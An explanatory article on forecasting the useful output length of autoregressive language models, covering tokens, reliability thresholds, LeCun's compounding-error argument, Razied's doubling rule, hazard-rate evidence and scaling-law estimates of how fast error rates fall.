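# Forecasting how the useful output length of language models grows as error rates fall

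## What is being forecast

A language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, and it can make a mistake in any of them. A forecast of useful output length estimates how much a model can write before its mistakes make the result unusable, and how fast that length will grow as mistakes become rarer. This matters to anyone who wants a long report or a working program without checking every line. It is also relevant to a dispute that began in 2023 over whether models that write this way can produce long, correct work at all.

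### Tokens and autoregressive generation

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word, sometimes a single character or a punctuation mark. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In a sentence about the musician Chuck Mangione, for example, "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four (Cook, 2025, *The difference between tokens and words*).

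OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens are about 75 words, so 10,000 tokens are roughly 7,500 words, or fifteen pages. The ratio varies by model because developers split text into tokens in different ways. One edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one Claude model and about 555,000 for another.

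Nearly all current language models write one token at a time, a process called autoregressive generation. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including its own output, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text, which is all that carries over from one step to the next.

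Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model may give "Canberra" a probability of 97% and "Sydney" 2%. The program usually picks "Canberra", but occasionally it picks "Sydney", and every later step then has to continue a text that contains that word. A plausible continuation might describe a parliament house overlooking the harbour. The model cannot go back and delete the word. It can only write a correction later in the text, and such corrections are rare in ordinary prose.

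An early mistake can do more damage than a late one. A wrong figure in the first paragraph of a budget makes every total below it wrong, while the same mistake in the last line affects only that line. Many mistakes, such as a misspelt adjective, don't affect what follows.

### Useful output length

The useful output length of a model is the longest output it completes acceptably at a stated reliability threshold. A figure for this length means little unless it comes with both the threshold and a standard for what counts as acceptable.

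One choice in a forecast is what counts as an error. It could be a wrong digit, a false claim, a program that will not run, or a contradiction in the plot of a novel. The choice depends on how the output will be used. Suppose a report of 10,000 tokens makes 200 factual claims, three of them false. An editor who plans to check everything will accept it as a draft, but a lawyer who plans to file it with a court cannot. By the lawyer's standard, the report fails at the first false claim, which may be on the first page.

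A program of 10,000 tokens has about a thousand lines, at ten tokens per line. A misspelt variable name may stop it from running, but the error message usually leads the programmer to the mistake in minutes. A plus sign in place of a minus in a tax rule is worse, because the program still runs and sends out wrong bills. A false comment does no immediate harm, because the computer ignores comments. The program is as long as the report, but the two differ considerably in the share of tokens that can ruin them and in the chance of noticing an error in time.

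The error rate is the chance that a given token or step is wrong in a way that matters. A step is a larger unit, such as one line of a calculation or one action on a computer, and confusing the two units makes an estimate badly wrong. An output of 10,000 tokens will contain about a hundred errors at an error rate of 1% per token, but only about one at 1% per step if each step is a hundred tokens long.

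The other choice is the reliability threshold, the required chance that the whole output succeeds. Suppose a model writes 100 reports at each of several lengths, and an editor accepts 80 of those at 4,000 tokens and 50 of those at 12,000. The model's useful output length is then 4,000 tokens at an 80% threshold and 12,000 at a 50% threshold. Whether it "can write" a 10,000-token report depends on which threshold the customer needs. Someone who can easily discard bad drafts may accept 50%, while a hospital would want 99% or more, and at that threshold the same model's useful length might be a few hundred tokens.

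### Context window, output limit and time horizon

Model makers publish a context window and an output limit for each model, but neither is the useful output length. The context window is the most text, input and output together, that a model can take into account at once. The output limit is the most tokens that a provider lets a model write in one response. OpenAI's specification page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and an output limit of 128,000. The current edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens and the same output limit for its four latest Claude models.

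By the rule of thumb above, 128,000 tokens are about 96,000 words, the length of a novel. The output limit does not show whether any of these models can write a good novel in one response, and it depends partly on how the provider runs its service. Anthropic allows the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 128,000 tokens in an ordinary request but 300,000 in a trial version of its discounted batch service. The limit does cap the length of a single response, so a forecast that exceeds it has to assume either a higher limit or a text assembled from several responses.

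Many models write intermediate reasoning, called thinking, before their answer. OpenAI counts these hidden tokens as output, so they leave less of the output limit for the answer. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, a model that uses 100,000 for thinking has 28,000 left. Anyone who measures useful output length should therefore say whether it includes thinking.

The third quantity, the time horizon, measures tasks rather than text. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Like useful output length, it depends on a threshold, and the two will often rise together. But an expert's minutes don't convert to a model's tokens at a fixed rate, because a programmer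 may spend a day finding a fault that takes one line to fix, while a long text may need little thought if it is only being copied.

Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer than for the software and research tasks of its original study, partly because the models perceive images poorly. A single number for how long a model can work leaves out these differences, and a single number for how much useful text it can write could be just as misleading.

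### LeCun's slide and Razied's argument

The question took its present form after a debate at New York University on March 24, 2023. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness invited speakers to debate whether language models need sensory grounding (some contact with the world through senses) to mean and understand anything. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at the university and at Meta, argued that they do. His opening slides included the claim "Auto-Regressive LLMs [large language models] are doomed".

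LeCun repeated his argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at the University of Washington, with a drawing of a tree whose branches are all the possible sequences of tokens. A smaller tree inside it contains the correct answers. If any one token has probability *e* of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. LeCun added that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

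In Twitter posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training, including the now standard training on people's ratings of a model's answers, can make *e* smaller. But he thought that training could not eliminate the problem, and that the remedy would be a model that is just as fluent but not autoregressive.

The argument depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. He did not drop the conclusion, though, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he repeated the word "doomed" at a New York University seminar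 in September 2025.

LeCun described what happens as outputs get longer, but did not say how much longer they would get as *e* fell. Razied, a user of the internet forum LessWrong who at first agreed with LeCun, added that step while explaining his argument. Razied wrote that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat", and yet it "merely doubles the length of its coherent sequences". The reply post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes the explanation in full.

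Whether "merely" is the right word for this doubling depends on how quickly the error rate falls. Doubling is a poor return if each halving takes a decade of effort, but a very good one if the error rate halves every year.

Razied also gave reasons beyond the formula. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but as it generates, more and more of its context is its own output. Each new token moves that context a little further from anything in the training data. Razied's example was chess commentary in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after one. It continues as if the capture had happened, and the moves make less and less sense until the game is incoherent.

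Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of models' mistakes, each followed by its correction, many times larger than the internet. Behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to imitate recordings of an expert, has the same difficulty. The expert rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

Unlike LeCun, Razied blamed training by pure imitation rather than the writing of one token at a time. Razied thought a model that had seen enough corrected mistakes could stay coherent for a long time. If that is right, a change in training could lengthen outputs by much more than the doubling rule allows, without the kind of redesign LeCun called for.

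Another commenter objected that models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text grows. Razied conceded this for factual errors but maintained a more abstract claim about how probable a model's text would be as a piece of human writing. Razied argued that the ratio of this probability for a typical model text of *n* tokens to that for a typical human text of the same length shrinks like exp(−τ*n*), where τ is a positive number that depends on how far the model's habits differ from people's. Long outputs would then always be unlike the text the model was trained on.

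The claim is weaker than it looks because τ need not be positive. A model that always picks the word people would most probably write next produces text that is more probable than typical human text, though duller. The reply post makes the more practical objection that people need a long text to make sense at each step, given what came before, rather than to match something a human would probably have written.

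In the same exchange, Razied suggested that different abilities have different coherent lengths, which would mean that a forecast has to specify the kind of text it covers. In Razied's view, grammar might never fail in a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, however long the output, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. A model might likewise be able to write unedited forum posts endlessly. Scientific papers should be much harder, because researchers do their thinking in private and publish only the result, so there are few examples of errors being corrected.

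Razied also repeated the chess example with GPT-4, which kept making legal, decent moves for much longer than GPT-3.5. Razied said it broke down after about thirty moves, but in the posted record this happened at Black's 25th move, where all three moves GPT-4 proposed were illegal. One game is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if better models stay coherent for longer and still fail eventually. A few days into the discussion, Razied wrote that "doomed" was a much stronger statement than they now believed, though they would still be somewhat surprised if imitating text turned out to be enough.

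### What a forecast needs

The doubling rule converts error rates into output length. A forecast also needs a starting length, measured on a stated kind of text at a stated reliability threshold, and a rate at which errors fall.

In a made-up example, a model's useful output length is 4,000 tokens at a threshold of 80%, and its error rate per token halves every year. Under Razied's rule, the useful output length reaches 32,000 tokens after three years and 128,000, today's usual output limit, after five. If errors halve every six months instead, it reaches 128,000 in two and a half years. At a threshold of 50%, the same model starts at 12,000 tokens and reaches 384,000 after five years of yearly halving. All of these dates change if one error tends to cause others or if the model catches most of its own errors, because length then no longer simply doubles when the error rate halves.

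## From an error rate to an output length

The same rule is behind LeCun's slide and Razied's doubling. Let *e* be the error rate per token, and suppose that a single error ruins the output. If each token is right with probability 1 − *e*, whatever came before it, then an output of *n* tokens is free of error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, an output of 100 tokens is free of error about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

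A forecast starts from the reliability threshold and asks for the length. Call the threshold *s* and set (1 − *e*)ⁿ = *s*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −ln(*s*) / *e*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e* when *e* is small. At an error rate of 1%, the exact length for a 50% threshold is 69.0 tokens and the approximate length is 69.3. Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for steps rather than tokens. It uses the accuracy per step (1 − *e*) instead of the error rate and rounds the length up to a whole step.

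The expected number of errors in the output is *n* × *e*, so each threshold sets a limit on expected errors: 0.69 for a 50% chance of success, 0.22 for 80% and 0.01 for 99%. Razied's doubling rule, that halving the error rate doubles the length the model can write, therefore holds at every threshold. Doubling the length at a fixed error rate squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at 4,000 tokens succeeds 64% of the time at 8,000 and 41% at 16,000.

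The rule works equally well when length is measured in steps instead of tokens. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per token is about 1% per hundred-token step. The 50% length is then about 6,900 tokens, or 69 steps.

### The error rates that long outputs require

Solving the same formula for *e* gives the highest error rate per token at which a model can still reach a given length at a given threshold.

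| Output length | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 7 in 10,000 | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 7 in 100,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 in a million | 2.2 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

An output ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% at the same length needs an error rate 69 times lower. The most demanding entry, 100,000 tokens at 99%, allows one serious error in about 7.5 million words, or nearly eighty novels.

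For a given model, the 99% length is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% length. A model that can write 12,000 tokens at a 50% threshold can write about 3,900 at 80% and about 170 at 99%. Beyond 99%, each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by ten. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) derived the same ratios for tasks measured in human working time, assuming a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is always the same.

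The factor of 69 between the 50% and 99% lengths is a little over six doublings, so if the error rate halves every year, the 99% length reaches any given figure about six years after the 50% length does. Ord estimated a delay of about four years for task time, because he used a doubling time of seven months.

High thresholds are also hard to check. A model has to succeed about 300 times in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives no dependable figure even for 95% reliability, because the dataset was too small. Most figures for 99% will therefore be calculated from figures for lower thresholds, and they depend on the rule being right.

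### The pessimistic and the optimistic reading

LeCun keeps the error rate fixed and lets the output grow, so the chance of success tends to zero however small *e* is. He gave the formula without conditions in his slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard. By September 2025, according to PPC Land, he had added "assuming independence of errors".

Sinha and colleagues keep the threshold fixed and let the error rate fall. The length then grows without bound, and it can grow exponentially even while gains in accuracy shrink. By their formula, a model with 50% accuracy per step has a 50% length of one step. Lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps require accuracies of about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, which are successive gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 percentage points. On a test of single steps, progress seems to be slowing, although each gain doubles the length of task the model can finish.

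The effect is even larger at high accuracy. Improving from 99% to 99.1% per step adds about eight steps to the 50% length, while improving from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 350. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares this with chip manufacturing, where hundreds or thousands of steps in a row must all succeed. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9% of the time, 36.8% of the chips are usable, compared with about 90% if each step works 99.99% of the time. On a test that needs 1,000 correct tokens, the same improvement would make a task that looked out of reach look nearly solved.

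Both readings use the same algebra but differ on how *e* will change. Exponential growth in length requires the error rate to halve at regular intervals, which the formula does not guarantee. If the error rate fell only in inverse proportion to time, length would grow linearly. How quickly more training lowers the error rate is an empirical question, which the next section takes up.

LeCun's conclusion holds only if the error rate stops falling too early for the lengths people want. An error rate above zero isn't enough, because nobody needs outputs of infinite length. Suppose the rate leveled off at 1 in 100,000 per token. The 50% length would then stay at about 69,000 tokens, too short to produce a novel reliably, but a customer who wanted 5,000 tokens would get an error-free output 95% of the time.

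### A constant error rate

Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. If another model of errors fits the data better, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". Miranda lists three assumptions (a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery), but the rule also assumes that every token counts and that there is one clear standard of correctness. The forecast length can be too long or too short, depending on which assumption fails.

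A forecast based on short outputs will overestimate the useful length if the error rate rises as an output gets longer, and underestimate it if the rate falls. Random variation from one token to the next has little effect, because the useful length depends almost entirely on the average error rate over the whole output.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule directly. It gave five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks with one right answer and an adjustable length, such as adding two long numbers or replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The models could not use a calculator or run code. Under the rule, accuracy should fall exponentially with length. Instead, on all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then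 collapsed. That length ranged from 7 to 344 letters, digits or other symbols.

Hou and colleagues describe this with a curve in which the error rate per step grows by a fixed factor with each step added to the task. With a factor of 1.01, which is within the range they found, the error rate per step is 2.7 times as high in a 100-step task as in a one-step task. Other curves fit about as well, so the collapse is better established than its exact shape. The test rejects the combination of a constant error rate and independent errors, but it doesn't show which assumption fails. At least for such mechanical tasks, a forecast from short outputs would be much too optimistic.

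Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fitted three curves to the success rates of nine models on four kinds of task. An exponential curve fit better than a straight line or a sudden threshold for 28 of the 36 pairs of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the longer runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises, but these averages appear to include steps taken after a first mistake, when an error such as a wrong balance may carry forward, so they don't show that a first mistake becomes more likely as a run continues.

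Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, avoided this difficulty by scoring the parts of each step separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. It had to number each record, add two figures and recognise records it had already seen. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for processing the current record stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5%. But for recognising repeats, the chance of a first error rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were further from their originals.

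The error rate also differs between outputs, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of a model's tasks have a per-token error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other half 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 tokens, applying the rule to the average rate predicts a 6% success rate. The actual success rate is 31%, because most of the easy tasks still succeed. A forecast based on the average error rate therefore underestimates how often long outputs succeed.

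A forecast that starts from the 50% length and works up to a higher threshold errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the length. In the same example, the 50% length is about 1,800 tokens and the 80% length is about 440, a ratio of about 4, whereas the rule gives 3.1. The 99% length is 18 tokens, so the 50% length is about 100 times as long, whereas the rule gives 69. The gap arises because the hard tasks start to fail at short lengths, and at a strict threshold those failures are enough to miss the target.

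*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* measured a similar gap, with 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. In a 2025 footnote, Ord warned that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. In a 2026 post, he nevertheless concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

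Zhao proves that the evidence doesn't support this conclusion. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with different but constant hazard rates can produce exactly the type of curve METR fits, and so can tasks whose hazard rates rise. Repeated attempts at the same task can help tell these cases apart, because attempts at a very easy or very hard task nearly always end the same way. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. The test gave some evidence of a rising rate for five leading models, but this depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data.

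### Independent errors

Errors are independent if a mistake at one token doesn't change the probability of a mistake at another. In practice they often cluster, partly because models tend to make more mistakes once their own mistakes are in the text. Sinha and colleagues found this effect in experiments described in a later section.

When errors cluster in a few outputs, a forecast from the average error rate is too pessimistic, because further errors in an output that already has one don't reduce the number of clean outputs. Suppose 100 outputs of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 errors in total, an average of 1 in 1,000 tokens. The rule predicts about 37 clean outputs, but if all the errors fall in ten of the outputs, 90 are clean.

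The forecaster can avoid this mistake by using the hazard rate, which is the chance of an error at the next token when there has been none so far. Multiplying together one minus the hazard rate at each token gives the chance of an error-free output, whether or not errors are independent. Clustering does shorten the useful output when readers tolerate a few errors, since a report may pass with one error but will not with ten.

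### No recovery

If a model repairs some of its errors, useful outputs will be longer than the rule predicts. In the simplest case, a checker catches 90% of the errors and the model removes them, so the effective error rate falls to a tenth and the useful length grows tenfold at every threshold.

Miranda proposes an alternative that changes the result more fundamentally, in which the model is either on track or off track. At each token, it goes off track with probability *e* if it is on track, and returns with probability *r* if it is off track. As the output gets longer, the chance of being on track tends to *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of zero. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recovery rate of 1 in 100, that chance levels off at 91%, whereas the original rule gives about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens.

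This alternative suits a calculation in which only the final answer counts. It suits a report less well, because a false claim on page two remains even if page ten is correct. Miranda describes how to test which model fits better but gives no measurements.

A model may also fail to recover from an error. In a second experiment with the ledger task, Serval made the model's own record number ten too high at one step. Without reminders, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number preceded each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20.

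### Which tokens count, and by what standard

Under the rule, an error in any token ruins the output. If only one token in ten can ruin it, and those tokens are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, useful outputs will be ten times as long as the overall error rate implies. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this objection to LeCun and argues that the coherence of a long text depends on a small share of key tokens. But if key tokens are also ten times as likely to be wrong, the extra length disappears. It is safest to count only the errors that ruin the output from the start, and a later section examines how common they are.

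Finally, the rule requires every output to be either acceptable or unacceptable, and it treats any output with an error as unacceptable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard, accepting any output within a set distance of a reference answer. For a program, the distance could be the number of failed tests.

Even a small tolerance for errors has a large effect at high thresholds. If errors are independent and the reader accepts one error per output, the 50% length grows by a factor of 2.4, but the 99% length grows by a factor of nearly 15. The 99% length is then about 1/11 of the 50% length instead of 1/69. A forecast that treats every error as fatal is most likely to be too pessimistic for customers who have the strictest thresholds but can accept an occasional error.

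An unclear standard moves the forecast the other way. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed. The ceiling depends on how much the request and its context reveal about the output the customer wants. More context can raise the ceiling, but it can't remove ambiguity in the task itself.

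Suppose 5% of requests are so ambiguous that the model always produces the wrong kind of report. This ceiling lowers the chance of success to 0.95 × (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 80% length is then 23% shorter than the rule predicts, and no output can reach a 99% threshold, however short it is or however low the error rate per token becomes.

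## How fast error rates fall as training grows

The rule gives a length for any error rate, so forecasting length requires forecasting the error rate. Developers usually measure a related quantity, the loss, because a computer can calculate it without a definition of a mistake. Measuring errors per token would require somebody to judge every token. The loss falls fairly regularly as training grows, and researchers have used this regularity to estimate how quickly outputs could lengthen.

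### Loss and the part that training can remove

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of existing text, a stage called pretraining. The loss at each position is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually comes next. In the earlier example, the model gave "Canberra" 97% and "Sydney" 2%, so the loss is 0.03 if the text continues with "Canberra" and 3.9 if it continues with "Sydney". Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, usually in text the model did not see in training.

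A perfect predictor would still have a loss above zero, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", hundreds of names are possible, and the best a model can do is give each one a probability equal to its true frequency. The perfect predictor's loss is the irreducible loss, and any additional loss a real model has is the reducible loss. In information theory, the reducible loss is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human text.

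### The power law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that DeepMind built to test it.

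Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. If a developer splits a compute budget *C* between size and data to minimize loss, the reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−αβ/(α + β)). The fitted values, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, give an exponent of −0.154. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point.

More than one laboratory has found this pattern, and it extends beyond text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found scaling laws for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the losses of two large training runs from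 experiments that used 300 times less compute.

Their models included small ones trained on far more text than the best split of compute between model size and training text would give. Developers often do this because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than an optimally sized model trained with the same compute, but extra compute lowers the reducible loss of both at about the same proportional rate.

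How fast error rates fall depends on the kind of text. For models limited by the amount of data, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the rate from two measurable properties of a text collection. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as more of the preceding text is available.

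Their measurements imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 36 times as much data for a collection of computer-written short stories and about 125 times as much for Wikipedia articles. The predicted rates agreed well with those of models they trained on the two collections.

In this theory, a model learns to use nearby words first. The distance over which it can use earlier text then grows roughly with the square root of the training data, so a hundred times as much data extends that distance a little more than tenfold. Mistakes that depend on distant text, such as a contradiction between page one and page ten, would therefore be among the last to disappear.

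### From loss to error to length

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use the power law linking compute to loss to estimate the chance of an error in an answer. They assume that the irreducible loss is negligible, which means that each token has essentially one right value. The probability of getting a token right is then exp(−*L*), where *L* is the reducible loss. If errors are independent, an answer of *T* tokens is entirely right with probability exp(−*LT*), so the chance of at least one error is 1 − exp(−*LT*), or about *LT* when *LT* is small. With a reducible loss of 0.0001 and an answer of 500 tokens, the exact chance is 4.9% and the approximation is 5%.

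Halving the error rate therefore means halving the reducible loss. The reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, so halving it takes 2 to the power 1/0.154, or about 90 times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues then use Sinha and colleagues' formula, in which length is inversely proportional to the error rate. On these assumptions, about 90 times as much compute doubles the useful output length at any fixed threshold.

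The paper's question is whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, and the answer depends on whether one measures loss or length. If an expensive model always has half the reducible loss of a cheap one, and their losses fall from 0.001 and 0.002 to 0.0001 and 0.0002, the difference in loss shrinks to a tenth. But the 50% lengths rise from about 690 and 350 tokens to 6,900 and 3,500, so the difference in length grows tenfold. In the paper's example, a programmer who checks a coding model's work every few hours gains less and less from the expensive model, while one who wants the longest possible task within a set error tolerance keeps gaining.

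The derivation gives a rate of improvement but not a usable starting length. The scaling law puts the reducible loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, at roughly a quarter. Treated as an error rate, that loss would make the model's 50% length about three tokens, although models of that size could write coherent paragraphs. Most of the reducible loss in ordinary text comes from giving acceptable words slightly wrong probabilities, which does no harm to the reader. The 90-fold figure can still be right, but only if the rate of errors that ruin an output falls in the same proportion as the loss.

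### How long each doubling would take

Converting the 90-fold figure into a doubling time requires knowing how fast compute grows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a figure that Longterm Wiki reproduces. From 2010 to 2024, it grew 4.4-fold a year.

Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. If they add a further factor of three a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

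The doubling times below are the logarithm of 90 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth. The right-hand column uses a corrected version of the Chinchilla law, in which halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. The correction comes from Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who re-analysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and obtained values for α and β that Majumdar quotes as 0.348 and 0.366. All the doubling times are calculated from these inputs and are not published forecasts.

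| Yearly growth | Doubling time at 90 times the compute | Doubling time at 49 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.4-fold, no better algorithms | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Compute fivefold, no better algorithms | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Compute fivefold, algorithms threefold | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

At 1.7 years per doubling, a tenfold increase in length takes about five and a half years.

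The growth rate for algorithms is less certain than the one for compute. A 2023 model by Epoch AI, described below, used a factor of about 2.5 a year from research on computer vision, with an 80% range from 1.8 to 6. If compute grows fivefold a year and each doubling takes 90 times the compute, this range gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.1 years.

A participant in the online discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* pointed out that Epoch AI's later estimate for language models covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023. It is also hard to say what counts as a better algorithm. According to another comment there, Gopher, an older DeepMind model, matched the later Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and Gopher's paper described no method that obviously explained the difference.

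Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Fogelson and colleagues, found that many improvements save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a single yearly factor would be too low for the largest models and too high for small ones.

The power law may fit less well as models grow. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss into three components and argues that only one, Error-Entropy, follows a power law. That component dominates the loss of small models, which is why the law fits them well, but its share shrinks in larger ones. According to the paper, the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the law predicts. If so, the next halving will take more than 90 times the compute.

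### The direct approach

Three years before Fogelson and colleagues, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI used the loss to calculate a length in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method became known as the direct approach because it worked from the scaling law itself, whereas an influential 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra worked from comparisons with the human brain.

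Barnett had tried a simpler method in 2021, extending the trend in language models' prediction scores until it met an estimate of the human level. He explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the new method, that the Chinchilla law exposed a problem with this approach. If the human level means the irreducible loss, a model needs infinite compute to reach it. Barnett therefore had to ask how close to the irreducible loss a model needs to get.

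The answer used a measure called *k*-performance, the average number of tokens that a judge, such as a trained expert, has to read before reliably telling the model's output from a human expert's. In chess, the measure would count moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a program, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster.

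The method assumes that a model nobody can tell from an expert must be as competent as the expert. But a model can match an expert's competence without behaving like one, just as a program can play a game brilliantly in a way no human would. The method therefore gives a rough upper bound on the compute needed.

The calculation assumes an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities of every token in both human and model text. The judge starts at odds of one to one. Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds slightly, by the KL divergence on average. The judge stops at a chosen confidence, such as 90%, or odds of nine to one.

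If the divergence is 0.01 per token, this takes about 176 tokens on average, and at 0.005 it takes twice as many. The KL divergence is the reducible loss, so *k*-performance doubles whenever the reducible loss halves, and each doubling again requires about 90 times the compute.

The relationship between compute and *k*-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as linear, is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. A tenfold increase in *k*-performance takes about three million times as much compute.

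People are worse than an ideal judge at telling a model's output from human writing, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor. A factor of 50 means a person needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. They guessed the factor's value but proposed an experiment to measure it.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* took its values from an internal poll with a median of 53, a 15% chance of a value below about 10 and a 15% chance of one above 290. Another poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length that a model would have to sustain. This range was based on the typical length of a scientific paper, because a model that could do science as well as scientists would probably transform the economy.

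For example, with a slowdown of 50, a paper of 5,600 tokens and 90% confidence, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.016, about one-fifteenth of Chinchilla's. Under the original law, reaching that loss takes a few times 10³¹ operations, around 50 million times what Chinchilla used. Barnett's own central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. The largest training run at the time had used about 10²⁵ operations.

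Epoch AI combined such requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. The model's median date was 2029, with a probability of 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, and a 10% chance of a date after 2084.

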